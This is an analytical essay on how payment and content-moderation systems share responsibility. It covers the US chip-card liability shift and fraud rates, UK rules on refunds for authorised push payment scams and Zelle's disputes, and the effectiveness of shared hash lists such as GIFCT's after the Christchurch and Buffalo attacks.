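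In 2011 and 2012 the US card networks announced that liability for counterfeit fraud would shift on 1 October 2015. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration* (Hayashi, 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City study, explains who would pay for this fraud from that date.

| | Shop's terminal reads chips | Shop's terminal does not |
|---|---|---|
| Card has a chip | Card's bank pays | Shop pays |
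| Card has no chip | Card's bank pays | Card's bank pays |

Hayashi estimates that counterfeit fraud on the biggest networks in 2015 cost about 9 cents for every $100 of in-person debit spending. For a shop with $1 million a year in such sales, that is about $900. Before the liability shift, a new terminal would have saved that money for the card-issuing banks, but afterwards the shop kept the saving. The rule also gave each bank a reason to issue chip cards, because the shop paid for the fraud only if the card had a chip. Nobody had to inspect anything, because the type of card and terminal determined who was responsible.

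US shops adopted chip terminals quickly. According to Visa (2019), the number of shops with them rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million, or 80% of US storefronts, in June 2019. Hayashi reports that, for credit cards and ordinary debit cards, the share of in-person transactions using both a chip card and a chip terminal rose from under 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022. Petrol stations had until October 2020 to switch.

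### Did counterfeit fraud fall?

Losses to counterfeit cards did fall at first. The Federal Reserve (2018) found that they dropped from $3 billion in 2015 to $2.6 billion in 2016. Visa reported a much larger drop by March 2019, of 87% at shops that had upgraded and 62% across all US merchants. The 62% figure is the better guide, because some of the fraud that left upgraded shops may have moved to the others.

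Hayashi's later figures for debit cards are less encouraging. Most American debit cards work on two kinds of network. Visa, Mastercard and Discover traditionally asked for a signature, while the networks that grew out of cash machines asked for a PIN.

| Counterfeit losses per $100 of in-person debit spending | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, Mastercard and Discover | 9.0 cents | 6.6 cents | 9.1 cents |
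| PIN-based networks | 3.2 cents | 4.4 cents | 1.7 cents |

On the biggest networks, the counterfeit rate was no lower six years after the shift than before it. In France and Australia, the rate was about 0.1 cents. Losses from lost or stolen cards on the biggest networks nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 cents. Many other countries had introduced PINs along with chips, but these networks kept using signatures and stopped requiring them in 2018.

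Visa's figures and Hayashi's don't necessarily conflict. Visa included credit cards, compared one month's dollar total with another's, and stopped before 2021. Hayashi covered only debit cards from larger banks, and had to assume that these banks' mix of in-person and online spending matched the rest of the industry's. Credit cards may have done better, but the Federal Reserve has not estimated their in-person fraud rate since 2016. Even so, Visa's infographic shouldn't be treated as settling whether the policy worked.

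The liability shift solved the free-rider problem it was aimed at, since nearly everyone bought the equipment, but it couldn't make up for weaknesses in the networks' requirements. A shop could install the required terminal and still accept a stolen card without a PIN.

### Fraud moves online

A chip offers no protection when a customer types a card number into a website. Counterfeiting made up 44% of US card fraud in 2015, and use of the card number alone made up 39%, according to Digital Transactions' *Counterfeiting's Reign As the King of U.S. Payment Fraud*. A year later, use of the card number alone ranked first and counterfeiting second. Slides from the Federal Reserve (2018) show in-person fraud falling from 12.17 to 9.34 cents per $100 of spending between 2015 and 2016, while remote fraud rose from 15.45 to 18.71 cents. Because these are rates, growth in online shopping alone can't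 explain the rise. One year's change is weak evidence that chips drove criminals online, but the Federal Reserve's later report on debit cards draws the same conclusion.

By 2023, remote purchases made up 54.3% of debit fraud and counterfeit cards 17.5%. Total debit fraud rose from 7.8 cents per $100 in 2011 to 17.6 cents in 2023. These figures cover only the larger banks' debit cards and exclude bank transfers, including scams in which customers send the money themselves.

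Merchants also bear a larger share of debit fraud losses, up from 38.3% in 2011 to 49.9% in 2023, while the card-issuing banks' share fell from 59.8% to 28.3%. The Merchants Payments Coalition, a lobby group for shops, blames the networks in *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants* and complains that merchants already pay for expected fraud through card fees. The Federal Reserve attributes much of the rise to the growth of online shopping, where merchants have long paid for most of the fraud. Their share of online fraud losses fell slightly. But the networks wrote the rules that make merchants pay, so the complaint has some force.

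More surprisingly, cardholders' share rose from under 2% to 21.8%, even though the liability shift did not change what they owe. The increases were especially large for prepaid cards and counterfeit fraud. Hayashi suggests that people may be reporting fraud later, or that banks may have become stricter about refunds, but nobody has established the cause. If banks are being stricter, customers are now paying for some of the fraud losses that were supposed to give companies a reason to improve.

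### Cutting merchants off

Networks also watch for merchants with too many chargebacks, payments that a bank takes back from the merchant after a customer disputes them. Merchants' banks do most of the investigating. Solidgate's *Mastercard scam merchant monitoring*, a payment company's guide to rules that took effect on 24 July 2026, explains that a bank must investigate a merchant within 72 hours of certain warning signs, such as a sudden fall in the share of the merchant's payments that card issuers approve. Merchants with less than six months of history face the strictest limits.

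A bank that cuts off a merchant for a serious reason must add the merchant to MATCH (recently renamed MATCH Pro), a shared list run by Mastercard that other banks must check before taking on a new merchant. The reasons include fraud, breaking PCI DSS and excessive chargebacks. Under the current rules, chargebacks are excessive if disputes exceeded 1.5% and came to at least $5,000 over the previous three months, according to The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine.

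An entry lasts five years. According to The Green Sheet, a merchant listed for breaking PCI DSS can be removed by fixing the problem, but for other merchants the usual way is to show that the listing was a mistake. The magazine describes several businesses that did so. One had never reached the chargeback limit, another was listed for fraud when its bank had really dropped it over a public controversy, and a third had followed practices that its payment companies had approved. These cases come from lawyers who specialise in such disputes, so they can't show how common mistakes are. Removals are rare, but that could mean either that banks make few errors or that merchants struggle to correct them.

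The list makes expulsion a stronger penalty than it was in the chemical industry, where an expelled company could keep selling. A merchant that no bank will accept loses its card sales, so a false entry can ruin an honest business. The bank that made the entry loses little if the entry is wrong, and it also controls the correction. Mastercard (2025) tells people in California who want to challenge their data to contact the bank responsible for the record, and forwards requests from elsewhere to that bank where appropriate. A merchant therefore usually has to persuade its former bank to correct the entry.

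## Why did voluntary bank rules on scam payments give way to law?

The chip-card liability shift settled who pays when a thief uses a copied card, but it doesn't cover people who are tricked into sending money themselves. Suppose a man phones a woman and says he works in her bank's fraud department. He tells her that criminals have got into her account and that she must move £10,000 to a safe one. She sends it to the account number he reads out, and the money is gone within seconds. The payments industry calls this authorised push payment fraud, because the customer authorised the payment.

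British law used to treat a bank as having done its job if it sent a customer's money to the sort code and account number she had entered, so it didn't owe her a refund if she had been scammed. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) oversees the UK's payment networks. Its *Authorised push payment (APP) scams* (2021) explains that this rule came from EU law and prevented British public bodies from ordering banks to refund scam victims. Since the PSR couldn't compel the banks, it encouraged them to write their own code.

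### The code of 2019

Industry and consumer representatives wrote the Contingent Reimbursement Model Code, which took effect on 28 May 2019. Eight banking groups had signed by then, including Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and Nationwide, and the Lending Standards Board's *The Co-operative Bank signs up to CRM Code* announced the ninth signatory. Together they handled more than 85% of transactions on Faster Payments, the system that carries most of the UK's instant bank transfers.

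The signatories promised to look for scams, stop criminals from using their accounts, and refund victims who were not to blame. They could refuse a refund if, for example, the customer had ignored an effective warning, had no reasonable basis for believing the payee was genuine, or had been grossly negligent.

Victims got more money back under the code. The industry returned about 19% of losses in the first half of 2019, mostly before the code began. Signatories returned 41% of the losses they assessed under the code in its first seven months, 38% in the first half of 2020 and 49% in the second half. But the PSR thought it unlikely that more than half of victims had acted irresponsibly, so the banks were probably refusing many people they had promised to refund.

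Refund rates also varied widely between signatories, from 18% to 64% over 2020. Differences in how the signatories interpreted the exceptions were a likelier cause than differences in their customers, who were broadly similar. The PSR also considered whether some banks had low rates because they stopped most scams and only reckless customers fell for the rest, but it found no close link between how much a bank's customers lost and what share it refunded.

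The exceptions gave each bank a lot of freedom, because it could refuse a refund if it decided its own warning had been effective. The customer then had to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which often overturned the refusal. The Lending Standards Board, the industry-funded body that oversaw the code, found that all nine signatories needed to improve their warnings, which were often missing.

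The Lending Standards Board had told the banks about several of these problems in April 2020. Fourteen months later, *LSB issues warning to CRM Code signatories over Authorised Push Payment (APP)* (2021) reported that the banks had still not fully fixed them. The board described "systemic failings" and wrote to the chief executive of every signatory. The banks had action plans with deadlines, but the announcement mentioned no fine, suspension or expulsion. So the scheme's own overseer found the compliance gap early but lacked the means, or the will, to close it quickly.

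### The levy that failed

In some scams, neither the customer nor the bank is at fault under the code. The signatories had promised to refund these victims too, but had not agreed on a permanent way to pay for it. Seven of them had been funding these refunds temporarily, and in July 2019 they tried to make other firms contribute. Through UK Finance, the banks' trade body, they asked Pay.UK, which runs Faster Payments, to charge every firm directly connected to the system a fee on its transactions. The fees would go into a shared fund for victims.

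The proposed levy would have made non-members pay to use the network, much as card networks impose security rules on shops. Pay.UK rejected it. According to *Overview of Pay.UK Decision* (2019), 12 of the 41 responses to Pay.UK's consultation supported the levy and 24 opposed it. Most payment firms favoured refunding blameless victims, but about two-thirds were unwilling to pay the levy.

Pay.UK reasonably objected that the fund would give banks with weak controls less reason to improve, because they could draw on money that more careful banks had paid in. But this objection applies to sharing the cost, not to compulsory refunds, and Pay.UK itself noted that a bank would have a strong incentive to prevent fraud if it had to refund its own customers in full. Pay.UK also thought it wrong to use the system's rules to make a voluntary scheme compulsory, and doubted that it could enforce the fee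 when so many firms objected. It said that a consistent solution across all payment systems would need regulators or Parliament.

By 2022 only ten banking groups had signed the code. Some smaller firms had practical reasons for staying out, such as its requirement for a 24-hour helpline. That May, UK ministers said in *Government approach to authorised push payment scam reimbursement* (2022) that they would change the law to let the PSR require refunds, a change Brexit had made possible. Their reasons were that some firms had made no commitment and that those that had were interpreting their obligations differently.

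### Naming the banks

The PSR published its first comparison of named firms in October 2023, more than a year after the government had decided to legislate. Earlier figures, which did not identify the banks, had helped make the case for a law. The named comparisons showed the public how much a victim's chances of reimbursement depended on which bank they used.

| Share of scam losses refunded | Signed the code? | 2022 | 2023 | 2024, before the law |
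|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSB | No | 91% | 88% | 80% |
| Nationwide | Yes | 78% | 87% | 85% |
| HSBC | Yes | 73% | 76% | 68% |
| Monzo | No | 22% | 17% | 25% |
| Danske Bank | No | 20% | 13% | 24% |
| AIB | No | 10% | 9% | 31% |

The last column covers payments made before 7 October 2024, so small changes from the previous year mean little. In 2022 the most generous bank and the three least generous were all outside the code. TSB had its own refund guarantee. It covered even grossly negligent customers, according to *The Contingent Reimbursement Model Code for APP scams, effective 28 May 2019*, a briefing by the law firm CMS.

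Signatories refunded 68% of losses in 2023, while non-signatories refunded 17%, or 48% if TSB is included. Membership was therefore a rough guide at best to how much a bank would refund. Rates also varied among signatories. In the PSR's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026), Lloyds refunded 49% and Nationwide 85%.

The comparisons also covered the firms whose accounts received the stolen money. The code asked these firms to keep criminals out, but the PSR pointed out in its report on 2023 that in practice only the victim's bank paid refunds. In 2024, before the law took effect, firms outside the 14 largest banking groups received 34% of the scam money but only 19% of the value of consumer payments. By number of transactions, they received 48% of the scams and 10% of the payments.

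These shares imply that a pound arriving at a smaller firm was about 2.2 times as likely to come from a scam as a pound arriving at a large bank. The PSR's summary puts the smaller firms' rate at 41 times the large banks', which doesn't match the PSR's own shares. Some firms had rates far above the average. At one small firm, nearly 11% of incoming transactions were scams, and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of financial firms, ordered the firm to stop taking new customers.

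Publishing the figures seems to have done little by itself to make firms more careful. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, found that firms used the data mainly to compare themselves with competitors and rarely gave it as a reason for spending more on prevention. It also found no clear sign that customers left the banks with poor results.

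### Compulsory refunds

The law replaced the code on 7 October 2024. Every firm that offers accounts with Faster Payments must now refund eligible victims, usually within five working days and up to £85,000 per claim. The Bank of England set similar rules for CHAPS, the system for large same-day payments. The victim's bank and the firm that received the money each pay half. Banks may deduct up to £100 from a refund and refuse customers who were not careful enough, but not those whose vulnerability made it harder to protect themselves.

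The equal split probably mattered most for firms that receive stolen money. If the woman who lost £10,000 had banked with a signatory, her bank might have refunded all of it, and the firm that held the criminal's account would have paid nothing. Now the two firms would each pay £5,000, or slightly less after any deduction. This gives receiving firms a financial reason to check who their customers are.

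Frontier Economics estimated that in the law's first year the value of these scams was 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Because the law applied to every firm at once, there were no unaffected firms to compare them with. Losses were also falling before it took effect, by 12% in 2023, according to the PSR, and by 18% between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024. Firms may have been preparing for a rule they knew was coming, but the whole fall can't safely be attributed to the law.

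More persuasive evidence is that the biggest improvements came where the law had changed incentives most. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming scam money cut those rates by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%. Some of that difference could be chance, since unusually high rates tend to fall anyway. But firms that had never signed the code also described larger changes to their controls than signatories did. One of these non-signatories told the evaluators that its chief executive had led a review of its defences. It called the refund rule "the main driver behind the investment".

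Victims are also getting more of their money back, although the figures have limits. The PSR (2026) reports that firms refunded £316 million in the 18 months to March 2026, which was 88% of the money in claims they judged eligible. They ruled out about 31% of all claims. These figures come from the victims' banks, and the PSR has no data from the receiving firms to check them against. Frontier Economics counted all confirmed domestic scams, including some the law doesn't cover, and found that refunds rose from 54% of losses to 65%.

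Refunds still vary widely between firms under the law. Former signatories to the code refund between 48% and 94% of losses, and other firms between 21% and 45%. Some of this variation reflects how firms record claims, or how many of their customers' losses fall outside the rules. But one firm rejected more than a quarter of cases because the customer had not been careful enough, while others never used that reason. The law still gives firms the same kind of discretion that weakened the code. The PSR says it has intervened with firms that comply poorly, and planned to consult on more consistent rules before the end of 2026.

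### Is it just an expensive refund scheme?

In the law's first year, the total that firms refunded hardly changed, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller loss. Their other costs rose by an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for detecting and preventing fraud. This evidence doesn't support very well the industry critics who call the law an "expensive refund mechanism" that does not stop scams, as reported in Payment Expert's *UK’s APP fraud rules branded an ‘expensive refund mechanism’* (2026).

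Before the voluntary code began, HSBC warned that refunds might make customers less vigilant. There is little sign of this so far. Firms reject only about 3% of claims for lack of care, although they also say this exception is hard to use. A better reason to doubt the warning is that only 24% of consumers knew about the refund rules in January 2025, and people are unlikely to become careless because of a protection they don't know about.

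A more serious worry is that criminals have moved to payments the law doesn't cover. Estimated personal losses from scams involving international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several fairly stable years. Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the law. Frontier Economics estimated the law's net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year. If the law caused the whole increase in international scams, and if scams that take longer to come to light fell as much as the others, the estimate falls to between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain.

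Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses to authorised scams rose to £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier. The figures come from UK Finance, which counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, often long after the payment, and includes scams the law doesn't cover. The rise is a reason not to assume that the first-year fall lasted, though it doesn't disprove that fall.

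The banks want technology and telecoms companies to face stronger obligations, because many scams begin with an online advert or a phone call. They would obviously benefit from sharing the cost, but their argument is reasonable, because the law makes the firms that move the money pay and charges nothing to a platform that carries the scammer's advert.

### Zelle and its owners

The United States had a similar problem on Zelle, a service for sending money between bank accounts within minutes. Seven large banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, own Early Warning Services, the company that runs Zelle. Federal law requires banks to refund transfers that a customer did not authorise, but generally not transfers that a scammer persuaded the customer to make.

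Zelle's operator could write refunds into the network's rules, which Pay.UK would not do. In June 2023, after pressure from Congress, banks on the network began refunding victims of some scams in which the criminal impersonates a bank, a government agency or another trusted organisation. The policy did not cover other scams.

In July 2024, staff of a Senate investigations subcommittee reported that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had refunded 38% of the Zelle payments that customers disputed as fraud in 2023, down from 62% in 2019. These figures come from the banks' own data and cover payments that customers said they had not authorised, so they are not directly comparable with the British figures.

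The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal consumer regulator, sued Early Warning and the same three banks that December. It alleged that the banks' customers had lost more than $870 million over seven years. According to the complaint, the banks did not share what they knew about fraudsters with others on the network, so someone caught at one bank could open an account at another. The bureau also alleged that the banks did not use the hundreds of thousands of fraud complaints they received to prevent more fraud, and that they broke Zelle's own rules by reporting incidents late or inconsistently.

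If that is true, Zelle had a compliance gap in a central part of its defences, because a shared network can spot a repeat offender only if its members report the first offence. Early Warning called the lawsuit legally and factually flawed and suggested that its timing was political. JPMorgan Chase said the bureau was overreaching by trying to hold banks responsible for what criminals do.

The bureau dropped the case in March 2025, six weeks after a new president took office, before any court had decided who was right. It cannot bring the same claims again. In August 2025 New York's attorney general sued Early Warning, but not the banks. The complaint alleged that users had lost more than $1 billion between 2017 and 2023, and that the company had drawn up basic safeguards in 2019 but not adopted them for years. Early Warning called the suit a political stunt that copied the abandoned federal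 case.

The company also says that more than 99.95% of Zelle payments go through without a report of fraud or a scam. This could be correct without answering the allegation about repeat offenders. In Britain in 2023, scams made up only 0.009% of Faster Payments transactions, but victims reported losing £341 million.

Britain's rules were harder to abandon than the American lawsuit, because a regulator chooses whether to bring a case and its next director can drop it. British ministers proposed a law that would require the PSR to publish draft refund rules within two months and impose them within six. Once in force, the rules applied to every firm on the payment system, and nobody had to prove in court that a particular bank had behaved badly. The government now plans to merge the PSR into another regulator, but EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Leave MoU Unchanged as Planned PSR Consolidation Awaits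 Primary Legislation* (2026) reports that the PSR keeps its powers until Parliament acts.

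## How well do shared hash lists catch known illegal content?

Online platforms warn one another about illegal files, such as videos of child abuse or terrorist killings, by sharing hashes, the short codes that identify the files. The American consumer regulator accused Zelle's banks of not giving one another similar warnings about fraudsters they had already caught. Hash sharing stops a great many copies, but the proportion is much harder to estimate because the organisations that run the lists mostly publish how many files they have listed, not how many copies get through.

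### How close is close enough?

An exact hash is a code that identifies one particular file, so a match is almost certainly right. The same file always produces the same code, but even a change too small to see produces a completely different one, so an exact hash can miss a copy that looks identical.

A perceptual hash is a code computed from what a picture looks like, so similar pictures get similar codes. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, runs the best-known shared list of terrorist material. GIFCT's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* says that perceptual hashes usually take more computing power to produce, store and use than cryptographic hashes, and recommends using a mix of both.

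With a perceptual hash, someone has to decide how similar two codes must be to count as a match. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| File | Code | Digits that differ from the listed image |
|---|---|---|
| Listed image | 10110100 | |
| Copy A | 10110110 | 1 |
| Copy B | 11100110 | 3 |
| Someone's holiday photo | 00111101 | 3 |

A platform that allows two differences catches copy A and misses copy B. If it allows three, it catches both copies but also flags the holiday photo, so no setting gets all three files right.

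Unrelated pictures seldom have codes this similar when the codes are longer, but a big platform checks so many uploads that accidental matches add up. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a platform receives a million uploads a day, of which 1,000 are copies of listed images.

| Differences allowed | Copies caught | Copies missed | Lawful files flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
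| 0 | 600 | 400 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 850 | 150 | 10 | 99% |
| 10 | 950 | 50 | 450 | 68% |
| 15 | 990 | 10 | 9,000 | 10% |

The best setting depends on what the platform does with a match. If a person looks at every flagged file first, moving from five differences to ten adds 440 wasted checks a day and catches 100 more copies, which is probably worth it. If the platform closes accounts automatically, the same change could shut out hundreds of innocent people a day.

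How close a match a platform should require also depends on how common the copies are. If only ten of the million uploads were copies, a platform that allowed ten differences would catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 450 lawful files, so only about 2% of its flags would be right. A platform where illegal copies are rare may therefore need to require a closer match. GIFCT does not tell its members how to use the hashes, so two members with the same list can catch very different shares of the same material.

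### Who decides what goes on the lists

Much of the matching of child abuse images relies on PhotoDNA, a perceptual hashing program that Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009. Microsoft gave it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit that receives platforms' reports of suspected abuse material and shares hashes of known files. In Britain, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), also a nonprofit, review reports and keep a separate hash list.

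According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Report 2025*, the foundation's analysts assessed 451,210 reports that year and confirmed that 311,610 contained or led to abuse material. They added 317,101 images and videos to the hash list. The foundation's *Trustees’ Annual Report & Accounts* (2025) describes a new service, Image Intercept, that lets smaller companies use the list too.

A platform that checks uploads only against a hash list will let through every copy of a file until an analyst adds that file to the list, whatever the platform's settings.

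NCMEC and the IWF can rely on legal definitions that legislatures write and courts interpret. In the United States, Britain and most other countries, possessing sexual images of children is a crime, and the offence depends mainly on what the image shows. Analysts still face hard cases, such as judging whether someone is 17 or 18.

Terrorist material has no equivalent definition. Governments disagree about who is a terrorist, and the same clip of a killing can appear in a recruitment video, a news report or an archive of evidence for a war crimes trial. So the companies had to negotiate a definition among themselves.

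Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT in 2017. At first they listed only images and videos from groups on the United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. This left out far-right attackers acting alone, and in 2019 the members added footage that attackers film of their own violence. After a review (GIFCT, 2021), they also added attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda.

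Each addition dealt with a real problem but moved the list further from anything a public body had decided. By the end of 2025, about 92% of the hashes were labelled with a type of behaviour. Roughly three-quarters of those labels were for glorifying terrorist acts, which is harder to define than a direct threat, and only 2% were for imminent, credible threats.

### What GIFCT's numbers can't show

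The approximate figures below come from GIFCT's report for 2024 and from GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Member companies at the end of the year | 33 | 39 |
| Hashes in the database | 2.3 million | 2.4 million |
| Distinct items | 408,000 | 408,000 |
| Incident activations | 7 | 14 |
| Activations that let members share hashes of an attack | 4 | 2 |

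A distinct item is a cluster of hashes for files that look the same, or nearly the same, to a person. The number of distinct items stayed level in 2025 even though the database grew by about 123,500 hashes. Members may have mostly added new versions of files already listed, or they may have removed about as many distinct items as they added.

GIFCT activates its incident process after an attack that people might exploit online. Activations doubled to 14 in 2025, but the number that involved sharing hashes fell from four to two, so the increase doesn't show that GIFCT did twice as much work to block footage of attacks. In September 2025 GIFCT widened the process, for example to cover attackers who were active online but did not film the attack. Eight of the 14 activations fall into the new categories. The 2024 total is also uncertain, because the later report lists only five activations for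 that year and leaves out Mumbai and Aleppo.

The number of hashes for each attack is no easier to interpret. At the end of 2025, the database held 119,764 hashes linked to a killing in Udaipur, India, and three linked to a bank shooting in Louisville, Kentucky, that the gunman had livestreamed. The Louisville count could be low because few people copied the video or because members found few of the copies.

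A platform can meet every condition for joining GIFCT without comparing any of its uploads with the database. It must ban terrorist activity in its published rules, publish regular transparency reports and commit itself to human rights, among other things, but on detection it needs only "a desire to explore new technical solutions". The 2025 report names 23 services that use the database or are connecting to it, and several, such as Facebook and Instagram, belong to the same company.

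*The terrorism database big platforms rely on*, an article in the newsletter New Public, criticises the lack of an enforcement mechanism and raises the concern that companies can point to their membership as proof that they are doing enough. The criticism is fair. GIFCT has imposed hardly any duty on members to detect content, so there is little room for a compliance gap.

A useful measure would be the share of copies of known illegal content that each member catches, and how quickly it catches them. An auditor could measure part of this without handling anything illegal. With the members' consent, the auditor would add hashes of harmless pictures to the database, upload the pictures to each platform and count how many it flagged. This would show which members check uploads against the list, but not how well they cope with people trying to evade it.

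### Christchurch, 2019

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. The video was new, so its hash was not on any shared list.

According to Facebook's account, quoted in Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook’s New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting*, the broadcast had fewer than 200 views and no user reports while it was live. The first user report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended. According to Rosen's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (2019), Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police. By then it had about 4,000 views, and someone on the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

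Once Facebook had the video, it could compute a hash and look for copies. Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019) reports that the company removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours and blocked more than 1.2 million of those, or about 80%, before they appeared on the site.

That is impressive for a video that nobody had listed the day before, but the other 20%, about 300,000 copies, did appear. The true success rate is below 80% if Facebook missed any copies, because the total includes only those it found. The number of removals also doesn't measure how many people watched a copy before it was removed.

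Facebook found some versions harder to recognise and added other kinds of detection, including some based on sound. It also shared more than 800 visibly different versions with other companies through GIFCT.

Outside groups kept finding copies of footage from the Christchurch attack. *Broken Promises*, by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, reported that videos of the attack were still on Facebook a year later. Facebook eventually removed, by its own count, 4.5 million pieces of content related to the attack. *White Supremacists Celebrate Anniversary Of Buffalo Terror Attack on Social Media*, by the campaign group Counter Extremism Project, describes a TikTok video containing Christchurch footage that had gathered more than 31,000 views in about seven weeks.

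After the Christchurch attack, GIFCT became an independent nonprofit with its own staff, and its members created an emergency procedure called the Content Incident Protocol. When GIFCT activated the protocol, it alerted every member and the government concerned, and members could add hashes of the attacker's footage to the database.

### Buffalo, 2022

GIFCT rehearsed the protocol with its members on 10 May 2022. Four days later, a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in a mostly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo, New York, and livestreamed the attack on Twitch.

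*The Buffalo Attack* (2022), a review by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, gives the fullest account of how footage of the attack spread. Twitch cut off the livestream less than two minutes after the violence began, and no more than 28 people had watched any of it. But someone, probably a viewer, recorded it, and millions of people eventually saw the recording on other platforms.

| | Christchurch | Buffalo |
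|---|---|---|
| Live audience | Fewer than 200 views | 28 viewers or fewer |
| How the broadcast ended | The gunman's broadcast ended before Facebook acted | Twitch cut it off |
| Distinct versions shared through GIFCT early on | More than 800 videos | About 130 videos and 740 images |
| Hashes in the database at the end of 2025 | 90,772 | 46,280 |

Twitch responded much faster than Facebook had, but a single recording is enough to start the copying. GIFCT activated the protocol about two hours after the attack and ended it the following evening (GIFCT, 2022).

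GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022), its review of the episode, acknowledges that its counts of distinct items do not show how far the footage travelled, or how often people viewed or uploaded it. The review also identifies two tools that were not ready when the attack happened. GIFCT had announced in 2021 that members would be able to share hashes of PDF manifestos and of links to terrorist content.

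The missing tool for links mattered because many people didn't upload the video to large platforms but posted links there to copies on smaller sites. Those sites usually were not GIFCT members, so they could not use the database. Facebook told Ofcom that people on Facebook and Instagram mainly shared links rather than the footage itself. Even if a platform had recognised every upload of the video, its users could still have followed links to copies elsewhere.

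Tech Against Terrorism found many of the surviving copies. This initiative, supported by the United Nations, searches for terrorist material and alerts any platform that hosts it. Within five days of the attack, it had found 105 copies of the video and manifesto on 26 platforms. By 27 May, Tech Against Terrorism (2022) had identified 133 links and sent 62 alerts to seven companies. Australia's online safety regulator also found copies after complaints from the public and ordered their removal.

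### Did the emergency protocol make a difference?

Ofcom compared the Buffalo attack with one in Memphis, Tennessee, where a gunman broadcast part of a series of shootings in September 2022. GIFCT activated the same protocol for both. After the Memphis attack, members added only about 50 distinct items in 18 hours, according to GIFCT (2022), and the footage spread much less than Buffalo's had. Ofcom concluded that the industry's response seemed to have very little to do with how far the footage spread. It gave more weight to the small group of committed followers who promoted the Buffalo video for ideological reasons.

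Two cases are too few to support a claim this strong. The comparison does suggest that the number of people trying to spread a video matters a great deal, but the Buffalo footage might have spread even further without matching. Some experts Ofcom interviewed believed that the database and protocol had significantly reduced the spread of such footage on members' platforms since Christchurch. Settling the disagreement would require data on the share of attempted uploads each platform stopped.

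A separate inquiry by New York's attorney general, Letitia James, published in October 2022, concluded that racist and violent content on 4chan, Reddit and other sites had radicalised the Buffalo gunman, according to Axios' *Buffalo mass shooting suspect was "radicalized" online, New York officials say* (2022). Ofcom reports that he wrote in his diary that he first saw footage of the Christchurch attack on 4chan. A surviving copy of a known video therefore probably helped to inspire his attack, so even a small share of missed copies matters.

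But much of what he read was ordinary text, which a list of known images and videos can't match. James's report also recommended restrictions on livestreaming, including broadcast delays. A delay could help during an attack, when a shared list is useless because no copy of the video exists yet.

The Counter Extremism Project was not satisfied with GIFCT's response. Its adviser Farid argued in *GIFCT’s Effectiveness In Curbing Extremist Content Online In Question* that GIFCT should analyse why it had failed to stop copies of the Buffalo video, especially after Christchurch. GIFCT's own review partly explains the failure by naming the missing tools, but it gives no success rate for any member.

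Progress on those tools has been slow. At the end of 2025, the database held only about 200 distinct texts from PDFs. GIFCT had hoped to add links by the end of summer 2022. Three and a half years after Buffalo, GIFCT's *2025 Annual Member Forum* (2025) describes members giving feedback on an "upcoming pilot project" for sharing them. A report by GIFCT and the UK Home Office found that extremist material was still available on file-sharing sites despite hash-matching, and that links to those sites were exceptionally hard to monitor.

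GIFCT has had more success in recruiting. Streamable, a video site that hosted some of the Buffalo footage, joined in 2024, and TikTok joined in 2025. Neither is among the 23 services that the 2025 report lists as using or connecting to the database. X, a founding member when it was Twitter, left in 2025.

### Who finds the files that should not be listed?

A platform can wrongly block a file in two ways. First, its software may match an innocent picture to a listed one that has a similar code. A reviewer who looks at the picture can usually see this mistake. Second, the software may correctly match a picture to one that should not have been on the list.

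Suppose a human-rights group posts a clip of a bombing as evidence of a war crime, and a platform adds the clip's hash to the shared database as terrorist propaganda. Other members' software then finds the group's copies on their sites. Their reviewers see that another company has already judged the clip, and a busy reviewer may not question that judgment. The clip could disappear from several sites within hours. The group can appeal to each platform, but winning one appeal doesn't remove the hash from the database.

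GIFCT stresses that adding a hash never automatically removes content from another member's site, because each member decides what to do about a match. This protects users if members review matches carefully, but GIFCT does not require them to.

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek called arrangements like this "content cartels" in a 2020 essay. Douek accepted that platforms sometimes need to work together, but worried that a few powerful companies could jointly decide what people may post across much of the internet, while nobody outside could see or challenge their decisions.

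Outsiders still can't see much, because only GIFCT and members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use the database. Even a researcher with access would see only hashes and labels, since nobody can easily turn a hash back into a picture and GIFCT does not store the originals. The platforms keep the originals only until their own retention periods run out. After that, perhaps nobody can check whether the hash belonged on the list. GIFCT says members may remove a hash when they no longer have the file, but it does not require them to.

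The main internal check is a feedback button, which lets members record whether they agree with a hash's labels and whether the file belongs on the list. GIFCT's *2023 Annual Transparency Report* (2025) describes workshops to get more members to use the button. Even so, only about 2% of hashes had any feedback at the end of both 2024 and 2025.

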